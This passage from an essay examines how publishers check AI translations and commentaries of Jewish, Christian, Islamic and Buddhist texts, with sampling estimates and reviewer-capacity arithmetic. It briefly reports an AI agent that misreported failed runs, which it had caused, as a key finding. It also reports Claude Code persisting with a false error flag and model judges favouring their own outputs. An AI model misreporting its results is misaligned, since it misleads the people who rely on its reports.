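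Other legal studies are less encouraging. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked models whether extracts from European Court of Human Rights cases were enough to explain a predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 at best. The expert's judgments were stable, but the models often disagreed with one another about the same document. The study used only 30 documents and older open models, so its numbers are uncertain. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared a model's marks on a Polish legal exam with those of the examining committee and concluded that the model was a bad judge of the answers.

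A Thai study helps explain why the results differ so much. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to bar exam questions. Where the marking rules prescribed how to score an answer, all 29 graders agreed well, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Where the rules left examiners to judge the quality of the reasoning, the humans split two to one between two coherent approaches. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and only one came close to the third examiner's marks, though not consistently.

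So a publisher that chooses a model judge for its agreement with a panel of experts will tend to get one whose scores reflect the majority's view. That is a serious problem for a guide to disagreements. If a medieval commentator's sentence allows two readings, the judge may mark down a faithful summary of the less common reading. It could also give a 9 to a summary that makes the commentator sound like the other commentators.

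*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to mean a model settling on one reading of an unclear text and sidelining the others. In one of its cases, an American judge asked a model for the ordinary meaning of a disputed legal term. The answer looked like a fact, although the parties were arguing over which meaning the court should adopt. Supporters of the practice reply that a model's typical reading may be more accurate than a judge's intuition and more consistent across cases. That defence works less well for Sefaria, whose guidelines say its AI is not meant to settle on one right answer.

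### When the judge makes the writer's mistakes

Having Claude judge Gemini's work was a sensible precaution, because models tend to favor their own writing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. An earlier summary of the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes how GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then mistakenly reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

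Detailed marking criteria do not remove a model judge's preference for its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this preference as a ratio, where anything above 1 means that a judge favors itself. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. Among the outputs that judges found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for coding but only 1.03 for health questions.

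When a model judge prefers its own answers, some of what looks like bias may be good judgment, since a strong model's answers often are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that try to separate bias from good judgment by using tasks with checkable answers or adjusting for quality. It also cites evidence that judges favor other models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might hope.

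*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It measured how similarly two raters score, and pairs of models averaged 0.16, while model-human pairs averaged 0.08. Both averages are low, but some pairs of models scored far more alike, and the three closest pairs each combined models from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-next and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.72.

These studies measure how models score text, and none tested whether Claude overlooks Gemini's errors in Hebrew commentary. It probably overlooks some, because the two companies train their models on much of the same public text, and an idiom that is rare there is likely to confuse both. Nataf found that Claude 3.7 often missed plays on biblical and rabbinic phrases. Claude Opus 3 is an older model and may well have given high scores to summaries that lost such allusions.

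Errors that both models make are the worst kind for triage. They end up in the unflagged summaries and usually read smoothly, so a reviewer who reads those summaries lightly is unlikely to notice them.

### The case for automated checkers

For most publishers, the alternative to a model judge is light review of everything. In the example, light review leaves 70 errors, while triage leaves 22. Even with a mediocre judge that flags only half of the errors, 40 remain. A model can also read the whole commentary behind every summary, while a human reviewer would be tired by the nine-hundredth. The panel of models in the Pali study missed none of the major errors that the human reader had found.

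Models can also recall far more of the material than they could when Sefaria built the guide. Green Prophet's *Can AI be your new rabbi?* (2026) reports on HalachaBench, a test of 60 questions from the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's ordination exams. The best of 17 models scored about 80 out of 100. The exam questions are harder in one respect than checking a summary, because a model checking a summary is given the commentary.

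Sefaria is developing automated checkers that would apply triage to translation, with a person editing what the second program flags. Checking translations suits a model better than judging summaries does, because every English sentence has a Hebrew one to match, and a skipped line should show up as a gap. eJewishPhilanthropy's account of the checkers doesn't mention any review of the passages they pass. In the worked example, dropping light review would leave 28 errors instead of 22, a small loss for 830 fewer readings. If the judge flagged only half of the errors, dropping light review would leave 55 instead of 40. Light review therefore mostly protects against a checker that is worse than its publisher thinks.

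Sefaria divides the work more cautiously for its chatbot, the Library Assistant. *Getting Evals Right for a Jewish AI Chatbot* explains that a script tests whether links lead to real pages, and a model judge tests whether the chatbot stays within its limits, for example by declining to issue a rabbinic ruling. Human experts judge whether the chatbot chose good sources and answered the question. They read random samples as well as answers that users have complained about.

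A model's review is also easy to repeat. Claude Opus 3 came out in 2024, and current models are much more capable. Sefaria could have one of them rescore the whole Pirkei Avot guide without redrafting it, then ask staff to read only the summaries that passed the first time but now score five or below.

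## The Aruch HaShulchan, where 100 passages stand for 24,161

In 2026 Joshua Broyde, an AI specialist at Google Cloud, published an English translation of the entire Aruch HaShulchan, a code of Jewish law that Rabbi Yechiel Michel Epstein wrote in the nineteenth century. The code has about 3.4 million words, roughly eleven times as many as the Hebrew Bible, according to the count in Brand's *Quantifying the Jewish Canon*. Google's model Gemini 3 Flash translated it in a few days for $40.73, and nobody had checked most of the translation when Broyde published it.

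Broyde's *Translating the Aruch HaShulchan with AI* describes the method and reports that a second model found mistakes in 17 of 100 randomly chosen passages. He calls the translation a first-pass working text. He published the sample size, the grades and several of the mistakes, so readers can work out what conclusions this kind of review supports.

### How Broyde made the translation

Broyde downloaded the Hebrew from Sefaria. The legal code has 24,161 numbered passages, averaging about 140 words. He sent each one to the model separately, along with a style guide for rabbinic titles and stock phrases, a few sample translations, and an instruction to keep the original's structure. Because the model processed each passage without its neighbours, its spellings varied, and Broyde mentions in *About This Project* a clean-up script that made 13,756 replacements. An AI assistant wrote the software.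 The whole project took perhaps 30 hours of his time.

Gemini can do more reasoning before it answers, which costs more. Broyde compared four reasoning settings on 20 passages, judged the translations about equally good, and chose the cheapest. The most expensive setting would have cost about $1,300.

Twenty passages are too few to settle this. If 17% of passages contain a mistake, a sample of 20 will include three or four with mistakes, and a setting that halved the mistakes would leave one or two. Luck could easily produce or hide a difference that small. In the one comparison Broyde prints in full, a Passover passage ends with an abbreviated reference to a commentary called Korban Netanel. The cheapest setting expanded it to Ketzot HaChoshen, a different book, while the other three got it right.

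Broyde's impression is that wrongly expanded abbreviations account for a third to a half of all the mistakes. If the costlier settings fix most of those, spending about $1,260 more would have removed well over a thousand mistakes, far more cheaply than any scholar could. One example isn't enough to show whether they do, so it would take a trial on a few hundred passages to find out.

### What the second model found

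OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received each of the 100 passages with its Hebrew and put the translation into one of four categories. Broyde ran the test three times and took the majority verdict, or the most serious one if all three differed. The last column below shows the results scaled up to the whole code, using the method explained in the next part.

| Grade | Passages out of 100 | Range for the whole code |
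|---|---|---|
| Good | 29 | 5,100 to 9,300 |
| Needs better style | 54 | 10,700 to 15,300 |
| Mistake | 17 | 2,600 to 6,200 |
| Egregious error | 0 | 0 to about 700 |

One of the published mistakes comes from the laws of menstrual purity. Epstein discusses a woman who sees blood "due to sexual intercourse", a phrase the Hebrew abbreviates to two letters. The model expanded the letters as "from the Torah", so the English has a rule about "one who sees from the Torah." The phrase makes no sense, so it alerts the reader to a mistake. In another passage, the model changed a reference to the fifth chapter of a Talmud tractate to the eighth. That English reads well, so a reader would discover the error only by looking up the chapter.

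Broyde defines an egregious error as one that inverts or distorts the author's meaning. He illustrated it for the judge with an invented mistranslation in which adding the words "not only" reverses Epstein's view of a rule about building a festival hut. The category is sensible for a legal code, where a lost "not" can turn a prohibition into a permission, but it is narrow and excludes wrong citations and meaningless clauses.

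A sample of 100 passages can't support Broyde's conclusion that language models have "essentially solved" rabbinic Hebrew translation at the level of legal accuracy. The draft is still impressive for the price, especially as Sefaria's earlier trials on another legal work, the Mishnah Berurah, went badly.

### What a sample of 100 supports

If we assume for now that the grades are correct, 17 mistakes in 100 passages suggest about 4,100 in the whole code. Another random hundred might have contained 12 or 23, so the estimate should be a range. The usual 95% interval runs from about 11% to 25.5%, or from 2,600 to 6,200 passages. If the true rate were outside that interval, a result of 17 would be rather surprising.

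For egregious errors the count was zero, and zero in the sample doesn't mean zero in the book. If a share *p* of all passages is egregiously wrong, the chance that 100 random passages include none of them is

(1 − *p*)^100

The chance of a clean sample is 37% at *p* = 1% and just under 5% at 3%. With 95% confidence, the clean sample therefore rules out rates above about 3%, which is about 700 passages in this code. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the highest plausible rate after *n* clean passages is about 3/*n*.

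The judge, GPT-5.4, may also miss errors. If it catches only half of the egregious ones, it would flag 3% of passages when the true rate is 6%, and the clean sample would be consistent with about 1,400 egregious passages. There may be far fewer, or none, but the sample can't be used to distinguish these cases.

To rule out a rate of egregious errors above 1 in 1,000, a publisher would need to have about 3,000 passages reviewed with no such errors found. If reviewers found one, the publisher would need about 4,700 passages in total. These numbers barely depend on the length of the work, which makes sampling attractive for a large corpus. A sample of 100 passages would be almost as informative about a library a hundred times larger.

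The weaker assumption is that the grades are correct. *MITRA-zh-eval* found that a model's scores tracked experts' ratings of Buddhist translations better than older automatic measures did, so using a model was reasonable. But the model judges in the Pali study missed more than half of the known minor errors. If GPT-5.4 missed half of the mistakes here and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 34%. It was also given each passage in isolation, as the translator was, so both could miss a misreading that only the previous passage would reveal.

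Models also raise false alarms. In the festival-hut example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had flagged Gemini's correct translation as an error. Broyde says he "had to fight with it" before it dropped the objection. An editor with weaker Hebrew might have accepted the change and reversed the meaning of a correct sentence.

A scholar could have graded the same 100 passages. They contain about 14,000 words, so grading them at 500 words an hour would have taken 28 hours, nearly as long as Broyde spent on the entire project. This grading would probably have been the most useful addition to the test, because it would have measured both the translation and the judge.

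Even perfect grades would not show that any particular passage is correct, and correcting the 17 known mistakes would remove only about 0.4% of the estimated total. A reader who looks up a ruling would know that roughly one passage in six has a mistake, but not whether that passage does. The average chapter has 16 passages, so if mistakes were spread randomly, only about 5% of chapters would have none. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes are likely to cluster where there are many abbreviations.

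### When text arrives faster than anyone can check it

Suppose a publisher produces *P* words a year and its scholars can check *C*. If *P* is larger than *C*, the backlog grows by *P* − *C* words a year, and the checked share of the text tends towards *C*/*P*, even if everything had been checked at the start.

*C* depends on how fast a person can compare a translation with its source. Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* cites two studies in which professionals correcting machine translations averaged about 700 words an hour, one on a bank's financial texts and the other on a novel. The slowest person working on the novel managed 402. *Empirical studies of revision* notes that checking against the source is slow because there is twice as much text to read. A legal code full of abbreviations should be harder to check than a novel, so 500 words an hour is a plausible assumption, though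 possibly too high.

A scholar working 1,500 hours a year checks 750,000 words, so checking the Aruch HaShulchan takes about four and a half years. At the Kli Yakar pace, which is an estimate from page counts, it takes five to ten years.

If a publisher released one work of this size every year and employed one such scholar, its backlog would grow by 2.65 million words a year and the checked share would settle at 22%. A new book arriving after the first year would wait three and a half years before its checking began. Five scholars could keep up. But Broyde needed only about 30 hours per book, so one person working full-time could in principle release 50 a year, and checking them would take 227 scholars. With one scholar, the checked share would be less than half of 1%.

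Gemini made the first draft almost free, at $40.73, but did not reduce the cost of checking it. Broyde compares the $40.73 with the price of a professional translation, which at 5 cents a word would be about $170,000. That price would include a person working through the text line by line. Paying a scholar $25 an hour to check Gemini's draft at 500 words an hour would also cost about $170,000.

### kjvstudy.org and its 31,102 notes

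Broyde's website warns that AI "can and does make mistakes" and tells readers to consult a rabbi before acting on the text. It doesn't claim that anyone reviewed the whole translation. The free King James Bible study site kjvstudy.org claims more. Kenneth Reitz, a software developer, made the site, and Anthropic's Claude wrote its verse-by-verse notes on Hebrew and Greek words, history and theology.

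*Building a Digital Study Bible with AI* (Reitz, 2026) counts notes on 12,321 verses and describes the work as two months by one person and one AI. Reitz set a Reformed theological perspective, wrote rules against empty phrases, and says he reviewed the output. At five minutes a verse, reviewing the notes would take 1,027 hours, or 17 hours a day for two months, while he was also building the website.

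The essay's count was already out of date. Reitz's *Commit Graph* (2025), a public log of changes to the site, records notes on 13,165 verses in the early afternoon of 2 December 2025 and on 23,097 at 2:40 the next morning. That is one new note every 4.7 seconds for thirteen hours, so nobody can have checked them as they arrived. A week later the notes covered the whole Bible.

Reitz could have gone back to the notes afterwards. By August 2026, according to KJV Study, they came to 6.7 million words, about 216 per verse. At 250 words a minute, a person could read them all in about 450 hours, which is a few months' work. Checking the Hebrew, the Greek, the dates and the cross-references would take about 2,600 hours at five minutes a verse, and five minutes isn't long for a note that contains all four.

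KJV Study's "About" page describes each entry as "carefully reviewed and curated". That could be true if the review was a quick read for tone and doctrine, but it is very hard to believe that every entry was checked against sources. Reitz later described a modest division of labour, in which the AI handled "the scale" and he handled "the vision and the care."

He is also far more open than most publishers. A page on the site written in the model's voice, *A Note from Claude*, warns that a Hebrew parsing or a historical claim may be wrong and asks readers to check. Anyone can inspect the files and send corrections. The log is also public, so outsiders can see what kind of error his process caught.

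It caught many inadequate entries. Early on 3 December the log listed Exodus and 1 Samuel as complete. By early afternoon Claude had rewritten all 1,144 Exodus notes, because a log entry describes the originals as template filler about the "linguistic nuances" of the Hebrew. It had also added commentary to 572 entries in 1 Samuel that contained only the verse. The earlier count had evidently included every entry that existed, regardless of its content.

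Six days later, Reitz removed 36 notes on verses that don't exist. Eleven of them explained verses 15 to 25 of a chapter in 1 Chronicles that ends at verse 14. Comparing the number of notes with the number of verses exposes this kind of error, but it can't detect a false statement in a note on a real verse. Neither the counting nor the search for filler required anyone to know Hebrew.

Reitz's *Commentary Completion Report* (2025) marks ten new notes as "verified", but the checks it describes cover only word counts, formatting, required elements and whether software can open the file. None compares a note with a lexicon or a history book.

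The project had considered having human scholars review notes drafted by AI. A November 2025 plan in its files includes this option for the four Gospels and allows three to four months for their 3,779 verses. At that rate, the whole Bible would take two to three years. Claude finished its notes eleven days after the date on the plan.

### TafsirTool's spot checks

TafsirTool publishes English translations of classical tafsir (commentary on the Qur'an) beside the Arabic. It advertises fifteen works, although its page names only fourteen scholars. The Qur'an has 6,236 verses, so fifteen works with one entry per verse would contain about 93,500 entries. The real number is lower because some entries cover several verses and coverage is incomplete.

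TafsirTool says that a second AI, shaykhs (religious scholars) and its own staff spot-review the entries. It describes this as "Spot-checks, not full review", asks readers to use a report button, and calls the tool a beta. TafsirTool promises less than Reitz does, and its claim is much easier to believe. Readers can tell from it that most entries may have had no human check.

But TafsirTool doesn't report how many entries the shaykhs read, how it chose them, or how many were wrong. Readers can learn more from Broyde's test, even though it involved no scholar, because he reported a count. If shaykhs read 300 random entries and found four serious errors, TafsirTool could add that to the same page in one line. If they mostly read entries that users had flagged, their findings would improve those entries but couldn't be used to estimate the error rate for the rest.

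### Publish less, label more, or check on request

A publisher can keep *P* below *C* by releasing only what its scholars have checked. Sefaria did this with the Kli Yakar, and Broyde mentions that Aryeh Press is preparing a more heavily edited, AI-assisted version of the Aruch HaShulchan. This is the safest choice for a text that people will treat as authoritative.

The objection to holding a translation back is that it doesn't keep readers away from unchecked ones. Only a few parts of the Aruch HaShulchan existed in English before, and anyone can paste a passage into a chatbot. Francis Nataf, the Kli Yakar's editor, told Sefaria that people already use AI this way and that if Sefaria doesn't, others will, probably with less care. Publishing also lets readers correct a shared translation for everyone, whereas a chatbot may repeat its mistake to the next person who asks.

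So for a work like this one, publishing the draft with a clear label seems better than withholding it. The label should give the error rate, such as "a test found mistakes in about one passage in six", because "AI can make mistakes" is true of every machine translation and doesn't help readers judge how far to trust this one. Readers would still have to check the passages themselves. One commenter on Broyde's article recommends always using translations alongside the original, which is good advice, but only people who can read the original can follow it.

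Review on demand directs scholars' time to the passages people read most. Reitz could do this with his list of the 536 most-searched verses, which, according to his log, he used to decide which notes Claude should write first. Though only a small part of the Bible, those verses probably account for much of what visitors read. A scholar who reads Hebrew and Greek could review the notes on them in about 45 hours, at five minutes each, and the site could mark those notes as checked.

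Popularity is a worse guide to which passages to check in a legal code. Few people look up the rules for an unusual divorce, but those who do may act on them. A publisher could let readers request a check of a particular passage and save the result for the next person. The first reader would have to wait for the check or go ahead without it. Readers would also have to notice that they need a check, and a wrong chapter number or a plausible mistranslation gives them no reason to ask for one.

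### Checking by machine

Broyde expects proof-readers soon to look only at passages that the AI has flagged. By his figures, if GPT-5.4 graded the entire code and flagged 17% of it, a scholar would have about 4,100 passages to check. At 500 words an hour, that would take nine months, compared with four and a half years for the whole code. The scholar would also have to sample the passages that the AI didn't flag.

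Ordinary programs can help with narrower faults. Gemini occasionally wrote "poskekim" for *poskim*, the Hebrew for legal authorities, and a word list would catch every instance. A script could compare the chapter numbers in each Hebrew citation with those in the English. These checks take little effort to run and give the same answer each time. They would help less with the abbreviations, since the same letters can stand for different phrases and only the context shows which is meant.

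In mathematics, machine checking can go much further. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and notes that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). The program checks a million-line proof in the same way, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone could follow it.

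Someone must still confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what they are supposed to mean. If the author had defined "even" incorrectly, the checker would accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers. But a human has to review only the definitions and the final statement, which may fill a page or two when the proof fills thousands. *C* then grows with computing power, as *P* does, and the backlog need not build up.

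A translation has no such short part for a person to check in place of the rest. Every sentence makes a new claim about what the author meant, so each is more like a definition than a step in a proof. To build a proof checker for the Aruch HaShulchan, someone would first have to write the meaning of all 24,161 passages in a formal language. That would be another translation, which someone would have to check against the Hebrew.

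One of GPT-5.4's 17 flags shows how hard the checker's job would be. In a passage on communal taxes, Gemini wrote that householders "accept upon themselves a blessing" that each will give his honest opinion. "Blessing" is the ordinary meaning of the Hebrew word, so a dictionary check would pass it. GPT-5.4 flagged it, and Broyde agrees that "admonition" or something like it fits better. He may well be right, but he would have to argue it from how legal writers used the word, and another scholar could disagree.

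## Bible and Buddhist translation, and who writes the first draft

Sefaria and Joshua Broyde both had a machine write the first draft and checked it afterwards. Many Bible and Buddhist translators think people should write the first draft, even if software then helps to check it. They have argued about this in detail, partly because Bible agencies were short of qualified checkers long before language models could write drafts. Their evidence comes from translation, so it applies better to interpretive translation than to free-standing notes.

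### Who checks a Bible translation

United Bible Societies' position paper *Quality in Bible Translation* (2023) describes four stages of translation. Native speakers of the target language write a draft, the team checks it, other people review and test it, and a consultant examines it. At least one person on the team, the exegete, must be able to work from the Hebrew or Greek.

A training lecture from Biblical eLearning explains that to test a passage, someone reads it aloud to people in the community and asks them to retell it in their own words. If they can't say what happened in a parable, for example, the wording needs work. But listeners who know no Greek can't tell whether a clear translation is accurate, so the team also needs a consultant, a specialist who usually has a doctorate.

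The consultant often doesn't speak the language of the new translation, so someone makes a back-translation into a language the consultant knows, such as English or Swahili. unfoldingWord's *Translation Academy* recommends the same method for church leaders who have to approve a translation they can't read.

A back-translation can hide the error it is supposed to reveal. Suppose a team translates "servant" with a word that villagers take to mean a hired worker. If the back-translator knows the verse and writes "servant", the consultant sees nothing wrong. United Bible Societies has a related worry that a consultant may compare one English Bible with an English back-translation and never look at the source. It prefers that consultants talk with the translators and read the new text with a gloss under each word.

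Consultants also differ in how thoroughly they check, so the term "consultant-checked" is almost as vague as "reviewed by scholars". In some organizations they check every word, while United Bible Societies consultants often spot-check when they trust the team. Jones (2025), in *Accelerated Bible Translation*, recalls that consultants routinely checked many Philippine translations by correspondence while consultants in Indonesia discouraged the practice. Many checks in Africa involved no native speakers who were new to the text.

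Consultants are scarce. Funnell (2026), in *Group Consultation*, calculates that someone checking 100 verses a day would need 311 days for a whole Bible. Even at that pace, which allows less than five minutes a verse, a consultant who checks for 100 days a year would finish one Bible in about three years, and ten in a career.

Funnell's remedy is to check several related languages at once. In one session in Tanzania, the consultant Reinier de Blois displayed the Gospel of John in four languages, verse by verse. He compared lengths first, since a verse much shorter in one language than in the others may be missing something. He then compared sentence structure and key terms, and asked all four teams the same standard questions. Funnell thinks the method could increase a consultant's output tenfold and says that extra reviewers catch errors one consultant would easily miss. But the method also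 divides the consultant's attention, and a team may give up a good wording because the others chose something else.

### Where Scripture Forge comes in

SIL, an organization that supports Bible translation in small languages, released the drafting tool Scripture Forge in 2024. The software learns from books that a team has already translated, paired with the same books in a reference Bible, and then drafts other books. Typically a team has finished the New Testament and wants a draft of Genesis. Drafting a book took about eight hours in early 2024, according to Scripture Forge's *Learning from 2024*, and much less after a change to the training method.

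General progress in language models helps less here than it does with Hebrew or Pali, because many of these languages have only a few thousand speakers and hardly any written text. The team's own translation may be most of what a model can learn from.

Shrum (2025), in *Integration of Scripture Forge into Bible Translation Projects*, lists three uses for the tool. It can write a draft for the team to revise, produce a reference text that suggests wordings and shows what the team overlooked, or make the back-translation for the consultant.

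Using the same model to write the draft and the back-translation seems risky. If the model has wrongly learned that the word for a hired worker means "servant", it will use that word in the draft and then turn it back into "servant" for the consultant. The back-translation will look correct because the model made the same mistake in both directions. A native speaker who doesn't know the verse would make a safer back-translation.

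Roughly 300 projects were using Scripture Forge's drafts in October 2025. Wycliffe Global Alliance's *That's what good tools do* reports more than 400 since early 2024, but it seems to count every project that has used the tool. Jang's *The Impact of AI on Bible Translation* gives nearly 500, which includes projects still preparing to use it. About half of the teams that tried the tool went on using it in the past, and more recently about 60% have. It is a healthy sign in one respect that the other 40% stopped, because people who know the language are evidently willing to reject a draft.

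Opinions of the drafts vary widely. Jang, a translation consultant who trains teams to use them, says teams with a finished New Testament report "amazing" Old Testament drafts. Jones found early results in South Asia very promising. Both work with organizations that support the tool, and neither gives an error count.

In *AI Drafting of Scriptures*, Wade (2025) tested AI drafting on Apal, a language of Papua New Guinea. The model learned from Genesis, Exodus and most of the New Testament, then drafted Ruth and Jonah. Compared with the final versions, the drafts were not much more than 50% accurate. This figure is rough, because it counts changes of taste as errors and misses any mistakes that survived into the final text. It also describes the tool as it was at the end of 2024. Even so, Wade's judgment that the drafts were not worth using is understandable, since Sefaria's Francis Nataf thought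 even drafts with about 80% accuracy were no quicker to fix than to replace.

A national translator disagreed. He didn't mind how the first draft was produced, because working through it had affected his life. Many Bible agencies see that effect on translators as part of the purpose of the work, and an error count can't measure it.

*The Privilege of First Draft* (Heath 2025) makes the most direct case against AI drafts. Heath and colleagues asked the Scripture Forge team for several drafts of 1 Samuel and Psalms in Chadian Arabic, each based on different reference translations, and found many errors of meaning and much unnatural language in them. This partly contradicts Dekker (2025), who says in *AI in Bible Translation* that teams find the drafts more natural than accurate. The languages and training texts differ, so both may be right. Heath and colleagues also object on ethical and theological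 grounds, and conclude that first-language speakers from the culture should write the first draft. They welcome AI for research and quality control.

### Three ways to produce a first draft

A translation team can edit a machine draft, or it can write its own draft and consult the machine's as it would any other translation. *A Study of Equivalence in Methods of Using AI-Generated Drafts* (Duncan 2025) describes a field study that compared both approaches with drafting by hand. Prescience Labs, a research group, ran the study with the developers of Scripture Forge.

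The researchers measured the time spent on each draft and its quality. Afterwards, they tested how well the translators understood the passage, with questions ranging from simple recall to interpretation and application. The comprehension test is also useful for judging review, because a translator who understands a passage is better able to notice errors in a draft.

In its summary, SIL reports that the reference method was faster than drafting by hand, that consultants thought the quality was better, and that the teams understood the passage equally well or better. SIL doesn't mention how direct editing did. Publishers would most want that result, because Nataf edited directly and most publishers mean direct editing when they talk about reviewing an AI draft. The full paper, the direct-editing results and the number of translators who took part don't appear to be public.

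The summary leaves out direct editing, but this doesn't show that the method did badly. The good results for the reference method are also uncertain. If the consultants knew which drafts had involved AI, their opinion of AI could have affected their ratings. With only a few translators, one fast worker could produce the difference in speed.

In *Finding a Place for Computer Generated Drafts in the Scripture Drafting Process*, Stone and Duncan (2025) studied two projects, Chuka in Kenya and Ayta Mag-Indi in the Philippines. They recorded which combinations of computer drafts and major-language Bibles the translators used, how long the work took and what consultants said about the results. The public abstract describes these measurements but gives no figures. In it, Stone and Duncan insist that a computer draft can't simply become the translation.

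The Seed Company, another Bible translation organization, has a sensible procedure for teams that can't wait for better studies. Its *AI Drafting Guide* tells them to request a trial draft, compare it with one made by hand, and discuss the results with their consultant before deciding whether to continue. Teams that continue must keep the full checking process. This comparison measures quality in the team's own language, which a study in Kenya can't do.

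### What a draft does to its editor

Commercial translation offers more evidence on direct editing. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) cites research in which translators worked faster and made fewer mistakes when they edited machine translations than when they translated from scratch. It also cites a 2019 study that found edited translations simpler and more uniform in language than those written from scratch.

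Simple, uniform language is an advantage in a user manual, but in scripture or commentary it can remove meaningful features, such as a deliberate repetition or an echo of another passage. Each sentence may still be acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who only looks for errors won't notice the loss.

A bad draft can also lower the quality of the finished text. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared the work of translators and language-technology specialists who edited the output of several systems. The worse the machine's version, the worse the translators' edited texts tended to be. The specialists' texts showed no such decline, even when they edited the weakest system's output.

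According to an article by Wycliffe Global Alliance, criticizing a colleague's draft can be awkward or tense in some cultures, and criticizing a computer's is easier because nobody's pride is at stake. If so, team members should find more errors when they check a draft written by a machine. This is plausible, but the article gives no measurements.

### Letting the machine go second

SIL has also built a tool that works in the opposite order. AQuA (Augmented Quality Assessment) compares a finished draft with a reference translation and colours the verses that may need another look. SIL's *Translation Team Discovers Incomplete Verse Just Before Publishing* describes how teams in Asia ran it on a text that had passed every human check and was ready to publish. They found a verse with part missing, and words they thought were wrong or inconsistent. A consultant or trainee consultant confirmed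 the problems and said nobody would have found them before publication without the software.

This is a single success story from AQuA's maker, so it is weak evidence of how often the tool works. According to Bible History Daily, the tool sometimes flags passages that are fine. But the story shows that several rounds of human checking can miss an omission, the fault readers are least able to notice. A program that matches every phrase with its source can flag an omission without a reader having to notice it first.

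Flags seem to help even when people dislike them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators edit machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. They planted 13 serious errors, for instance by negating a statement or changing a number. Some translators saw suspicious words highlighted, and others saw plain text.

Translators with highlights edited 16 to 20% more of the planted errors than those without. Even if the translators with highlights edited every error, the others must have missed about one in seven or more, although they had the English original beside the draft. Yet most of the translators with highlights said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called them distracting. Only three translators per language worked in each condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the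 gap between the translators' opinions and their results is a good reason not to judge a checking tool by asking its users.

Italian translators who saw the highlights changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw them changed about a third less. A publisher that introduces highlights should therefore check whether its editors have begun changing sentences that were fine.

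Checking tools may also save at least as much time as drafting tools. Bible History Daily puts the first draft at only about 10% of the work of translating the Bible. If that is right, an instant draft saves at most a tenth of the work, and saves nothing if it makes the rest take 11% longer. One consultant who tried AQuA, a checking tool, guessed that it could raise overall efficiency by 10 to 20%. The work was divided very differently for the Kli Yakar, which had no community testing and mainly one editor.

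Whether a person or a machine should write the first draft depends on how many mistakes each draft contains and what share of them the reviewer finds. Suppose both drafts have mistakes in 4% of verses. If a person edits the machine's draft and finds 80% of its mistakes, 0.8% of verses are still wrong. If software checks the person's draft and finds 60%, 1.6% are still wrong, so in this example it is better for the machine to write the first draft.

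| Order | Verses wrong in the draft | Share of mistakes found | Verses still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts, person edits | 4% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Person drafts, software checks | 4% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Machine drafts badly, person edits | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Machine drafts, less skilled person edits | 4% | 50% | 2% |

With a draft as poor as the Apal drafts may have been, the same editor leaves one verse in ten wrong. If the editor's detection rate falls to 50%, the machine-first order loses its advantage even with a good draft. Models will probably keep producing better drafts, but the strongest arguments for human drafting are about the editor's detection rate.

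### 84000's rule

84000 translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English. The canon consists of the Kangyur, which contains the scriptures attributed to the Buddha, and the larger Tengyur, which contains mostly Indian treatises and commentaries. Under 84000's policy, AI may not write the first draft of any canonical text intended for publication. Translators also may not use AI as the main authority for choosing between two interpretations.

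84000 allows the use of AI to compare editions of a source, align Tibetan with English, and look for errors or omissions in a human translation. It also lets AI draft some commentary, such as glossary definitions and summaries, including those for introductions, provided a qualified person reviews it. That seems reasonable, because a translator who has just spent months on a text is about the best person to notice what a summary of it leaves out.

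At the end of a project, the translator fills in a disclosure form. The policy also calls for the full text of each prompt, the model, the date and the output. These records would show others what the model contributed, which the symbols on Sefaria's pages can't.

In a completed *AI Use Disclosure Form* dated January 2026, FitzHerbert reports using Claude to translate short pieces of Sanskrit word by word, to see where a Sanskrit manuscript differed from the Tibetan. He checked the answers in other dictionaries and put none of them directly into the translation. He named himself as the qualified scholar who had reviewed the AI's output. He gave the wording of his prompt but didn't archive the full prompts and outputs or specify which version of Claude he used.

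The missing outputs matter little here, since he used the model much like a dictionary. They would matter more if a translator had asked it to find omissions, because nobody could later tell what it had missed. Still, the form contains more information than most publishers provide, including an honest "no" to the question about archiving.

### Fluent errors

One of 84000's reasons for its rule is that fluent English hides mistakes. Its own translators and editors say that plausible output gives them a false sense of security. Jang, who favours AI drafts, likewise warns about small errors in otherwise natural text. The planted errors in the Italian and Dutch experiment are good examples, as is the Pali verse in which Māra's daughters promise to tie up their own father.

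This is a strong reason not to publish unreviewed drafts, but a weaker reason not to use AI to write drafts. People also make mistakes in fluent prose, and AQuA found an omission in a text that had passed every check. 84000 also says that models handle doctrinal nuance poorly, but that judgement is becoming outdated. The judges in the Pali study found few major errors in GPT-5.5's translations, although classical Tibetan may be harder.

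Better drafts only partly solve the problem, because editors find it harder to stay alert when mistakes are rare. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong, measure that danger more directly.

### Do editors lose the skill that review needs?

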